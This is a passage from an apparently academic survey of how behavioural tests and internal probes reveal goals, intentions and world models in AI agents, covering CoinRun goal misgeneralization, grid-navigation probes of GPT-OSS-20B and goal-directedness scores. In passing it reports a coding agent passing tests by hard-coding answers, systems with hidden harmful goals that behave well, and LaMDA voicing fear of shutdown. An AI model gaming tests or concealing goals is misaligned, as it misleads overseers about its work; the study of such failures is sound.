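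This comes close to Davidson's problem of causes that work in the wrong way. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. His nerves make him lose control of the car, and he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. They say Louis did not intend this death because he didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle. That explanation doesn't work for Davidson's climber, who knows who is on the rope. To explain why the climber didn't let go intentionally, we have to say that his hands slipped and he never chose to loosen them. The definition can't account for this, because it begins with the policy the agent chose.

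The definition so far relies on the agent's own beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always adapts in the best possible way and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems at most approximate this, and under the behavioural version alone, a very wide range of things that adapt would count as having intentions.

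One example from Ward and colleagues is a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put it directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and kept running to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course. Both programs had stopped learning by then, and the second was just applying a fixed rule to a different screen. In this example, then, Ward and colleagues treat the route through the level as the policy. On their account, a network that has stopped learning can have intentions, even though it might not count as an agent on Kenton's.

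They also tested GPT-4. When a user described what might be a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this is evidence that it intended the user to get help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and kept giving them if the user said "apple" instead.

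However, the instructions supplied that goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and points out that a model's response to an objective given from outside can be explained without assuming the model has one of its own. GPT-4 may still have intended the outcome, since employees intend to do what their employers ask. But the test can identify what a model is pursuing without showing where the goal came from.

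In the hardest case for the behavioural definition, a user asked GPT-4 to translate some French text containing instructions for making a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the new wording changed how it weighed helpfulness against avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real.

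The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. Adams and Dickinson used a second food to separate the effects of illness from the effects of spoiling the reward, and this experiment needs a similar control. The control could be a request that names the explosive without the user claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused that request, neither refusal would be evidence that it had wanted the user to learn.

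## The medical adviser and what flexible behaviour reveals about the inside

The small lookup table that passes the test in *Discovering Agents* only has to cope with one kind of change in a tiny maze. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt, have proved in two theorems that a system must contain information about how its environment works if it copes well with a great many changes, either in its surroundings or in its goals.

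### Coping with changed surroundings

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains its theorem with the example of a doctor who judges how much danger each patient is in. She moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She knows about the treatment, but she can't make decisions at random to see what happens. To keep judging well, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases are related to their symptoms.

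The theorem is about an agent's regret, *δ*, which is how far its average utility falls short of what the best policy *π\** would achieve:

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

Suppose an experimenter can fix the variables in an agent's environment at certain values, shift them, or choose at random between such changes. The agent knows what each change is but cannot retrain. If it has no regret under any of these changes, anyone who knows its decisions under all of them can reconstruct a complete causal model of whatever its success depends on, including which things affect which and with what probabilities. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstructed probabilities will be slightly wrong, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing.

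The proof relies on finding the exact point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose 20% of the patients on a ward have an infection that doesn't show. The doctor has to label each patient infected or healthy, and being right counts equally either way, so she labels them all healthy. Then she hears that an accident has certainly infected a random fraction *q* of the ward. The best label changes when a patient is more likely than not to be infected:

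$$q+(1-q)\times 0.2=0.5,\qquad q=0.375$$

An observer who didn't know the original figure could find the value of *q* at which the doctor switches labels and work back to 20%. Richens and Everitt recover the whole model by using mixtures of changes to all the variables.

Their proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment. The theorem therefore covers diagnosis, since labelling a patient doesn't make anyone ill, but not a mouse whose steps change where it is. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which is more than any real doctor could manage. An agent that copes with fewer changes would probably reveal only part of the causal model.

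### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, leave the environment alone and change the goal. In their theorem the agent's actions do affect the environment, so it covers robots and mice. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in
- the agent can get from any state to any other
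- the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change
- the agent has at least two actions and never chooses between them at random

A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as getting to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Let *n* be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence, and let *δ* now be the agent's failure rate. This means that for every goal of up to *n* subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can get an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

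$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Richens and colleagues obtain each probability by, in effect, offering the agent a bet. For example, a robot could be on the mouse's icy floor, where a step goes the way the robot chose 75% of the time, with an observer who doesn't know that figure. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left first, then try 100 times to step right from the middle square, and end up on the right more than *k* times. Or it can step right first, make the same 100 attempts, and end up on the right at most *k* times.

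The robot can't control how often it slips, so it can only pick the more likely result, and its first step shows which one it has picked. It should bet on more than 60 if *k* is 60, and on at most 90 if *k* is 90. A perfect robot switches at *k* = 75, so the observer estimates the probability as 75/100. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete world model.

Each attempt involves two subgoals, one for getting into position and one for the result, and the opening step adds another, so 100 attempts make a goal of 201 subgoals. With a perfect robot, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.043. With a robot whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible, the maximum error rises to 0.137, but 10,000 attempts would bring it down to 0.014. Even a robot this poor has to avoid absurd bets, such as betting that it will end up on the right more than 90 times in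 100. That would happen in less than one in a thousand runs of 100 attempts, so a robot that made that bet would do far worse than a tenth of the best possible.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. A robot that has to be on the right after its next step needs to know which action makes that more likely, but not how likely it is. It would step right whether its steps went as chosen 60% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't narrow down the probability of any outcome by watching such an agent, even if it always makes the best choice. The same choices would also be best in a world where all actions had the same effects, whatever those effects were.

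The theorem also implies nothing about what is inside a system with one fixed goal, such as a torpedo or a program that can only play Go, because nobody can give such a system a bet. An older theorem from cybernetics, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, was supposed to show that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which would apply even to a thermostat. But Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator must always respond to the same state in the same way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet this condition, but it doesn't seem to be a model of anything.

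Coping with new goals requires less knowledge than coping with new surroundings. Suppose a robot knows how its actions affect the readings of two gauges that always change together. It can plan for any goal that involves the gauges without knowing which one drives the other. But it needs to know this if someone turns one of the gauges by hand.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. The average error fell from 0.17, for the least experienced agents and the shortest goals, to 0.03, for the most experienced agents and the longest goals. This is encouraging because none of the agents met the theorem's conditions, since all of them failed completely at some goals.

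However, these agents planned with an explicit world model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment shows that the procedure can find a model where engineers have put one. Only the proof supports the claim that agents built without a model have one too. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random, though these yield less accurate models, and to environments that an agent can't fully observe.

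### What it means to contain a model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that machines could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting without explicit representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that no general agent can avoid learning a world model. But they add that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model. They haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or in what sense it knows anything about its environment, so Brooks could accept their result. Other researchers use "world model" just as loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term can refer to anything from video generators to learned simulators, and even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

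The observer recovers the model by giving the agent goals and noting its first moves. A lookup table with the same policy, built like Block's machine, would make the same moves, so the observer would recover the same model from it. The answers to the bets would take up little space. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 values of *k* for each, that makes 200,000 first moves, which would fit in 25 kilobytes. This table does no calculation. It contains a model of the environment much as a printed tide table contains information about the sea, in that someone can work out the probabilities from it.

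A table of first moves wouldn't achieve the goals, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A table that met those conditions for every goal would be impossibly large. A subgoal can be any set of the 100 combinations of state and action, and the agent may have to reach it now, at the next step or eventually. That makes about 3.8 × 10³⁰ possible subgoals and more than 10⁶¹ sequences of two subgoals.

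This helps the behaviourist about agency in one way. Some philosophers say that an agent must have a world model. If "having" one means what it means in the theorem, a system's behaviour determines whether it has one. Two systems with the same policy contain the same model, so nobody can use the model to show that one is an agent and the other isn't. But a model in this sense doesn't explain the behaviour, because it is a fact about the policy, just as Brad's jealousy, on the behaviourist view, is a fact about how he tends to behave.

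The theorem alone therefore doesn't satisfy people who require inner representations, but it does give them stronger evidence. A real robot that can pursue an enormous range of long goals must store what it knows about its environment in a more compact form than a table. The theorem doesn't show what that form is, or whether the information about the environment is separate from the information about the goal.

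Finding that out requires an intervention inside the system, like changing the stored location of the vacuum cleaner's charging dock. Experimenters have tried this with the maps they find inside language models. Richens and colleagues warn that such a test may be circular, because expecting a system to act consistently on an altered model more or less assumes that it already has a causal model. The risk seems avoidable if the experimenter tests for consistent behaviour instead of assuming it. A lookup table with one altered entry would not behave consistently.

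### Two models behind the same advice

To use these theorems, an observer has to know what an agent would do after many changes or for many goals. People usually know only what a system has done in one setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much that can reveal about what the system will do in other settings.

Bellot and colleagues' main example is an AI medical adviser that recommends treatment A or B for a disease. The result also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. They assume that the adviser chooses whichever treatment its internal model predicts will work best, and that this model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of both treatments in the setting where the adviser learned. They use the model as a mathematical description that fits the adviser's behaviour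 and make no claim about how the adviser is built.

Suppose doctors now want to use the adviser for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1, and that there are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. The table lists the treatments that work for each type, first at the patient's usual blood pressure and then, according to two possible internal models, with the pressure fixed at level 1.

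| Patient type | Usual level | What works at the usual level | First model, level fixed at 1 | Second model, level fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |

Without the second drug, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so an adviser with either model recommends B. Both models also fit the results at each level of blood pressure. Once the second drug fixes the level at 1, the first model predicts that A will work for 20% of patients and B for 80%, so the adviser should still recommend B. The second model predicts 80% for A and 40% for B, so the adviser should switch to A. The models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with blood pressure at level 1.

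The observer can still work out a range. Types 1 and 4 already have blood pressure at level 1. B works for both of them, who make up 40% of all patients, and A works only for type 4, who make up 20%, so among these patients B is ahead by 0.2. The remaining 60% might all do better on A or all do better on B. B's overall advantage, with blood pressure fixed, is therefore between

$$0.2-0.6=-0.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2+0.6=0.8$$

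Bellot and colleagues express this as two minimum values, −0.4 for B's advantage over A and −0.8 for A's advantage over B. If either were above zero, the observer could rule out the other treatment. They call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, whichever internal model it has, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical adviser is neither, but its past behaviour does provide some information, because both minimum values would be −1 without it.

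A system is easier to predict in situations like those it has already met. If 90% of patients already had blood pressure at level 1, and B was ahead by 0.2 because of them, then B's advantage would be at least 0.1 and the observer could rule out A. Records of the adviser's success in several different settings also narrow the range. But if the adviser's model may be slightly wrong about the original patients, the minimum values fall to −0.55 and −0.88 in one of the paper's examples. If the observer knows that something about patients' blood pressure will change but not what, they can't infer anything about the adviser's decision from its past behaviour.

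This kind of observation cannot reveal some inner states. For example, an adviser might be fair according to its own model, meaning the model predicts that each patient would have done just as well if they had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of the adviser's decisions and their results can show whether it is fair in this sense.

This does not refute behaviourism about agency, because two advisers with different models also have different dispositions. They would recommend different treatments to patients on the second drug, so doctors could tell them apart with one trial of that drug. But people who judge the adviser by its record can't tell which model it has, because the record is the same in both cases. Doctors also have a good practical reason to look inside the adviser, since they may not want to find out which model it has by trying the drug on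 patients.

### The coin that moved

Nobody doubted what the medical adviser was trying to achieve, but an observer can also be wrong about a system's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the original experiment in which the CoinRun program ignored the coin once experimenters had moved it. The training levels varied so much that the program couldn't rely on a memorised series of moves. It had to avoid whatever enemies and obstacles it met, and anyone watching would have said it was trying to reach the coin.

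But the coin was always next to a wall at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same thing, and the program's success was equally good evidence for either goal. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the program was as skilful as before, but it could have been either running to the right or heading for the wall. Further experiments suggested that it was running to the right. They also showed that the part of the program that chose the moves had learned a direction as a substitute for the coin, while the part that estimated future reward during training had learned a location.

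In another of their games, a program got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the program still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only wasted time. It now seemed to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, rather than just a means to the reward.

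The CoinRun program may not have had a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues define this kind of failure using Orseau's method, which requires a goal to explain the behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. They did that calculation only for a simple grid. For CoinRun, "keep right and jump over whatever is in the way" is quite a short mechanical rule. The experiment is stronger evidence that the program was not pursuing the coin than that it was pursuing something else.

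How often a program gets the coin can also be misleading, because coins often lie on the way to the end of the level and a program can pick up many of them by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved, but a baseline program got it in 55.50%. The small difference may have come from the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A better sign of a goal is what a program does after missing a coin. The same paper describes a program that continued to learn in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, and went back for the coin in a situation where the standard program got stuck.

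A little more variety in training makes a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the program pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Such levels also help the observer, because going for the coin and going to the end look the same in all the others.

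### Motives and moral outlooks

Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tried to measure how much behaviour reveals about different kinds of inner state. They had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters exploring a grid. Their prompts gave each character one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems". These were moral outlooks rather than beliefs about the world, taken from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, which classes characters as good, neutral or evil and as lawful, neutral or chaotic. They then trained other networks to identify the characters from more than a million recorded steps.

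The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. One common type of network identified the moral outlook 24% of the time, and a transformer, the type that language models use, did so 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The networks recovered 97% of the available information about motivation but only 16.3% of that about moral outlook. Chaotic evil characters were the easiest to identify, at 59.4%, and lawful neutral ones the hardest, at 23.2%.

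Starace and Soule's explanation is that a motivation affects behaviour directly, whereas an outlook is open to interpretation. A character seeking wealth repeatedly goes after resources, but a character that helps a stranger may be kind, may expect a favour in return, or may want an ally. This explanation is plausible, and Chisholm raised the same difficulty about inferring beliefs one at a time.

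The figures are less certain. Better methods might raise the 34%, a possibility Starace and Soule leave open, since changing the type of network had already raised it from 24%. One language model produced all the training behaviour, and the networks did worse on characters played by other models. The way Starace and Soule defined the motivations may also have made them easy to identify. For example, a character told to finish in as few actions as possible will almost always show that motivation in what it does.

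The prompts also may not be a reliable guide to what was inside. One chaotic evil character, whose motivation was speed, was offered a job as deputy to a cruel prison warden. It reported the abuse to the authorities, explaining that the desperate sobs sounded urgent. Starace and Soule think this sort of behaviour probably comes from Llama's safety training. If so, a network that failed to recognise the character as evil wouldn't have missed anything hidden, because the evil outlook in the prompt had little influence on what the character did. The low score for moral outlooks may partly reflect how weakly the prompts controlled the behaviour, as well as how little the behaviour revealed.

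## The language model among walls, keys and doors

Starace and Soule couldn't be sure whether the moral outlooks they failed to detect were hidden or barely present. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues also put a language model in a grid, but they gave it one plain goal and read its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. OpenAI has published the weights of the model they used, GPT-OSS-20B, so researchers can look inside it. They conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to determine how goal-directed a system is.

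### Finding the way to G

The model received each grid as text, with one symbol for every square: a wall, open floor, its own position or the goal, G. Its instructions were to reach G in as few steps as possible. It reasoned in writing, then chose one step up, down, left or right. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and had six densities of wall, from an open floor to a maze without any loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each combination, 300 in all, and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped a run once it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest route. They used a standard search program to work out the best moves.

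The model's moves followed a shortest route 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. They always did so on open floors, but only 66.6% of the time in mazes. That is still far better than moving at random, which would be right about a quarter of the time where only one of the four moves is correct.

Arghal and colleagues then reflected each grid, rotated it, transposed it (turning rows into columns), or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance (the smallest *p*-value listed for success or accuracy is 0.179). This doesn't prove that the changes had no effect, but with 300 pairs of grids a large effect would probably have shown up. The CoinRun program that had learned to run to the right would have failed if someone had swapped the start and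 the goal.

The model could see the whole grid at every step, so it could work out each move without remembering a plan. When Arghal and colleagues hid squares until the model came near them, it walked into walls, doubled back for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also doubled back and headed for known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left the version with hidden squares out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether such mistakes came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

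### The useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to G, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. Its instructions included the rules that it must pick up a key before it can open a door, and that it should go to the key first if a door was in the way. The model had to apply these rules to a new grid, which looks like planning, but it did not have to discover that keys are useful.

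Arghal and colleagues then used a third kind of grid, which had a key but no door. Two equally short paths led to G, and the useless key lay on one of them. They compared this grid with the same grid without the key.

| Grid | Reached G | Picked up the key | Moves on a shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% | 97.2% |
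| Two equal paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| Two equal paths, no key | 75.5% | – | 74.3% |

When there was no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The 75% is less striking because fewer than 3% of the moves were non-optimal, and perhaps half of those would have gone towards the key by chance, since most steps in a grid lead either towards a given square or away from it.

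The fall from 100% to 17% is at least as informative as the 17% itself. Removing the door made the key worthless, much as spoiling the pellets made them worthless to the rats, and in most runs the model left the key alone. A system that collected every key it saw would have done equally well with the door but kept collecting keys without it.

Preferring one of two equally short paths doesn't lengthen the model's route, so it could still be heading for G. Someone with two equally short ways home may likewise prefer the one past the bakery and still be going home. The model reached G four percentage points less often when there was a key, but with about a hundred pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance.

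Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also be part of the cause, because it included a long explanation of how important keys are, apparently even when there was no door.

### A blurred map

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to find out what the model had encoded about the grid. A probe received the coordinates of a square, along with activations from just before or just after the model's written reasoning, and had to classify what was in that square. A two-layer probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11-by-11 grids, where a simpler linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time.

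The overall figures are hard to judge because nearly every square is wall or floor, and knowing the coordinates helps if the outer squares are always walls, as they are in the prompt's examples. The position of G is a better test because it changes from grid to grid. The probe's best guess was on average less than two steps from G, even on the largest grids. But it also labelled several neighbouring squares as G and missed much of the walls' detail, so the map it recovered was blurred. After the model had reasoned, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

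Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier predictions. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model's reasoning and 66.49% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

This is some evidence of a plan, but random guessing is easy to beat. Routes often run straight for several squares, so predicting the same direction five times would probably be right more than 0.1% of the time. The model has usually settled on its next move by the end of its reasoning, so it isn't surprising that a probe can read that move.

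Arghal and colleagues also used the map to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the probe's map had been accurate. They infer that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The reverse comparison weakens this inference. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the probe's map were right on the real grid, while 48.3% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the probe's map. On the largest grids, the two figures were almost equal, at 61.1% and 60.1%. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the probe's map and about 87% were optimal on the real grid. An observer could therefore predict the model's moves at least as well from the real grid, which is visible without a probe.

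Arghal and colleagues think the probe's map does worse because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the moves fitted the map better than they fitted the real grid. Part of that improvement is automatic, though, because having more candidates makes a move more likely to suit at least one of them.

### Whether the map steers the model

A map that someone can read from a network may not affect what the network does. Arghal and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which is like changing the stored location of the vacuum cleaner's charging dock. They made pairs of small grids that differed in where the model or the goal was, so that the best moves differed too. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other.

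Copying a single layer of the network never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always did. When both grids called for the same move, copying did not change the move in any of the 144 runs, so the copying itself did no damage.

Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the information is spread over many layers. They may be right, but the successful interventions reveal little. Copying every layer at the squares of the grid is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is nearly the same as copying the answer. The experiment therefore confirms that the model responds to the grid, which its behaviour had already shown, but not that the model uses the map found by the probe to choose its moves.

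In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution. They put GPT-OSS-20B and two other models in five-by-five grids where the models could see only the neighbouring squares. They then trained a linear probe to read from a model's activations which move would bring it closest to the goal, given what it had seen so far. In 37.5% of situations, the probe identified the best move from GPT-OSS-20B's activations while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in only 0.1%. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may have been combining information that the model holds but never combines itself. Either way, a model can hold information that doesn't determine what it does.

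*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap in games such as simplified poker. Experimenters pushed a model's activations in the direction that a probe associated with an opponent holding higher cards, but this had only a weak effect on the model's play.

Luo and colleagues had more success with a different intervention. They learned how activations naturally change when one action becomes better than another, and then imposed that change. They steered a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, towards the actions that the probe rated more highly, which raised its average score in a simulated online shop from 0.358 to 0.452. This is better evidence than a probe alone that an internal state affects the model's choices.

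### What looking inside is required for

Arghal and colleagues claim that researchers have to look inside a system to describe how it represents and pursues its goals. This weak claim is almost bound to be true, because a description of representations has to be based on some evidence about them. They also make a stronger claim, that behaviour alone can't determine whether a system is goal-directed, for which they cite Rajcic and Søgaard's critique of behavioural scores, among other work.

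Their experiment gives little support to the strong claim if the question is whether the model is an agent. The behavioural results would be just as impressive without the probes. Finding nothing with the probes would also have been weak evidence, since the linear probe missed most of what the two-layer probe found. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. On that view, the model's behaviour in the grids was already some evidence of agency before anyone trained a probe. Someone who thinks agency requires a representation that guides action does need to look inside the model, but would also want to know whether the map guides its actions.

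The probes also didn't identify what the model was pursuing. Arghal and colleagues found its tendency to go for keys by adding and removing keys and doors, rather than with the probes. The probe that locates G doesn't show that G is the model's goal, because a model told to avoid G would also have to represent G's location. Running the same probe after that instruction would show whether the probe can distinguish a target from a hazard.

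They also worry about systems with harmful goals that behave well because good behaviour happens to serve those goals. This is a good reason to look inside a system, like the reason doctors had with the medical adviser. But the goal in the grids came from the prompt and wasn't hidden, so the study can't show that probes would find a hidden goal.

The strongest reason to look inside a model is that it can help explain the model's behaviour. Two models could make the same wrong turn, one because its internal map had a wall in the wrong place and the other because it had the right map but didn't use it. These errors might require different training to fix. Further behavioural tests, such as asking each model where the walls are, could help distinguish them, but a model's answer might not match the information that guides its moves.

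### Unable or not trying

Behavioural tests can also go some way towards separating a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares a system's actual result with the result it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

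$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here *R* is how well the task turns out, and 𝔼 is the average over many attempts. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 18, and the model averages 17, so its score is 2/3. A clumsy system can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

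The difficult part is estimating what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In the tower task, the model didn't know the heights of the blocks, but it could measure them as often as it liked. Each measurement was typically off by 10%, or one centimetre for a ten-centimetre block, and averaging nine would reduce the error to a third of a centimetre. In a separate test, they asked the model only to find the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had measured every block as carefully as it did in that test and stacked the two that seemed tallest.

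Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the model had to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. The hardest task combined building with measuring.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which newer models have since replaced. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. None appeared fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the results don't rule it out for them. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. The resulting towers were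 worse than they could have been.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Longer conversations didn't explain most of the shortfall. Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

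The score has two weaknesses as a measure of effort. If a model also cuts corners in the separate test, it will seem less able than it is, and its score will be too high. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. The score also measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers, for example, may measure each block only once because brevity competes with accuracy.

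This method answers part of Arghal and colleagues' worry about ability, but a perfect score isn't evidence of agency. A ten-line program that measured every block nine times and stacked the two tallest would also score 1, because it would always do everything it could.

### Signs copied from human text

Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by and about agents, which raises a difficulty that doesn't arise with torpedoes or rats. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a version of this difficulty the gaming problem in an essay on sentience, the capacity to feel (reprinted by York University's news site YFile, 2023).

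Andrews and Birch begin *To know if we've created sentient AI* with LaMDA, a Google language model that told an engineer in 2022 that it was afraid of being turned off. From a person, this would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA had learned from text that contained much information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so it could produce a convincing one whether or not it felt anything, and without intending to deceive.

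Non-verbal behaviour raises the same problem. Andrews and Birch describe a robot patient for training doctors, which registers pressure and produces a matching expression of pain. We can't tell from the expression whether the robot is in pain, because its makers modelled it on human faces. Octopuses and crabs don't raise this worry, since nobody has trained them on human behaviour. Andrews and Birch conclude that we should test for AI sentience by looking for "deep architectural features" that a system can't imitate, though they think we can't identify these features with present theories of consciousness.

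One response is to test only systems that have never been exposed to the relevant human writing. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains why this is hard with language models. A model presumably needs exposure to language about consciousness to understand a test of consciousness, but that exposure might let it pass by imitation.

For agency the dilemma is milder. A maze tests whether a system can get to G, which doesn't require knowing what philosophers have written about agents. The gaming problem weakens the evidence from what a model writes about itself, such as "I need to reach the goal", because many people have written sentences like that. It does less to weaken the evidence from actually reaching the goal, because a system can't fake getting through a maze the way a robot can grimace without being in pain. If the maze is newly generated,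 no text the system learned from contained the route.

Reaching the goal doesn't settle whether the system wanted to reach it. A model might produce the steps of someone pursuing a goal because those steps are a likely continuation of the text. In the odds formula, this raises the probability that a non-agent behaves flexibly. Testers can reduce the problem by making the familiar behaviour useless. If GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetches keys because characters in games do, testers can detect this in a grid without a door, where a key has no use, but not in one where the model needs the key to open a door.

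### Better tests of behaviour

In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) call for many more tests of this kind. They argue that researchers should study AI agents as biologists and psychologists study animals and people, because success alone may not show how a system succeeded. For example, two coding agents might both make a program pass all its tests, one by fixing the underlying fault and the other by just adding the right answers for the cases that were failing.

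They express this in terms of policies. Let *M* be the usual measure of success and *φ* the property that researchers care about, such as robustness. Success fails to identify the property if two policies can have

$$M(\pi_A)=M(\pi_B)\qquad\text{but}\qquad \phi(\pi_A)\neq\phi(\pi_B)$$

A good behavioural test *B* then has to give different results for the two policies:

$$\phi(\pi_A)\neq\phi(\pi_B)\;\Rightarrow\;B(\pi_A)\neq B(\pi_B)$$

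The grid with a useless key fits this description. GPT-OSS-20B reached G in 98.9% of runs there, so a model that ignored keys could hardly have reached it more often. Counting the keys each model picked up would distinguish the two.

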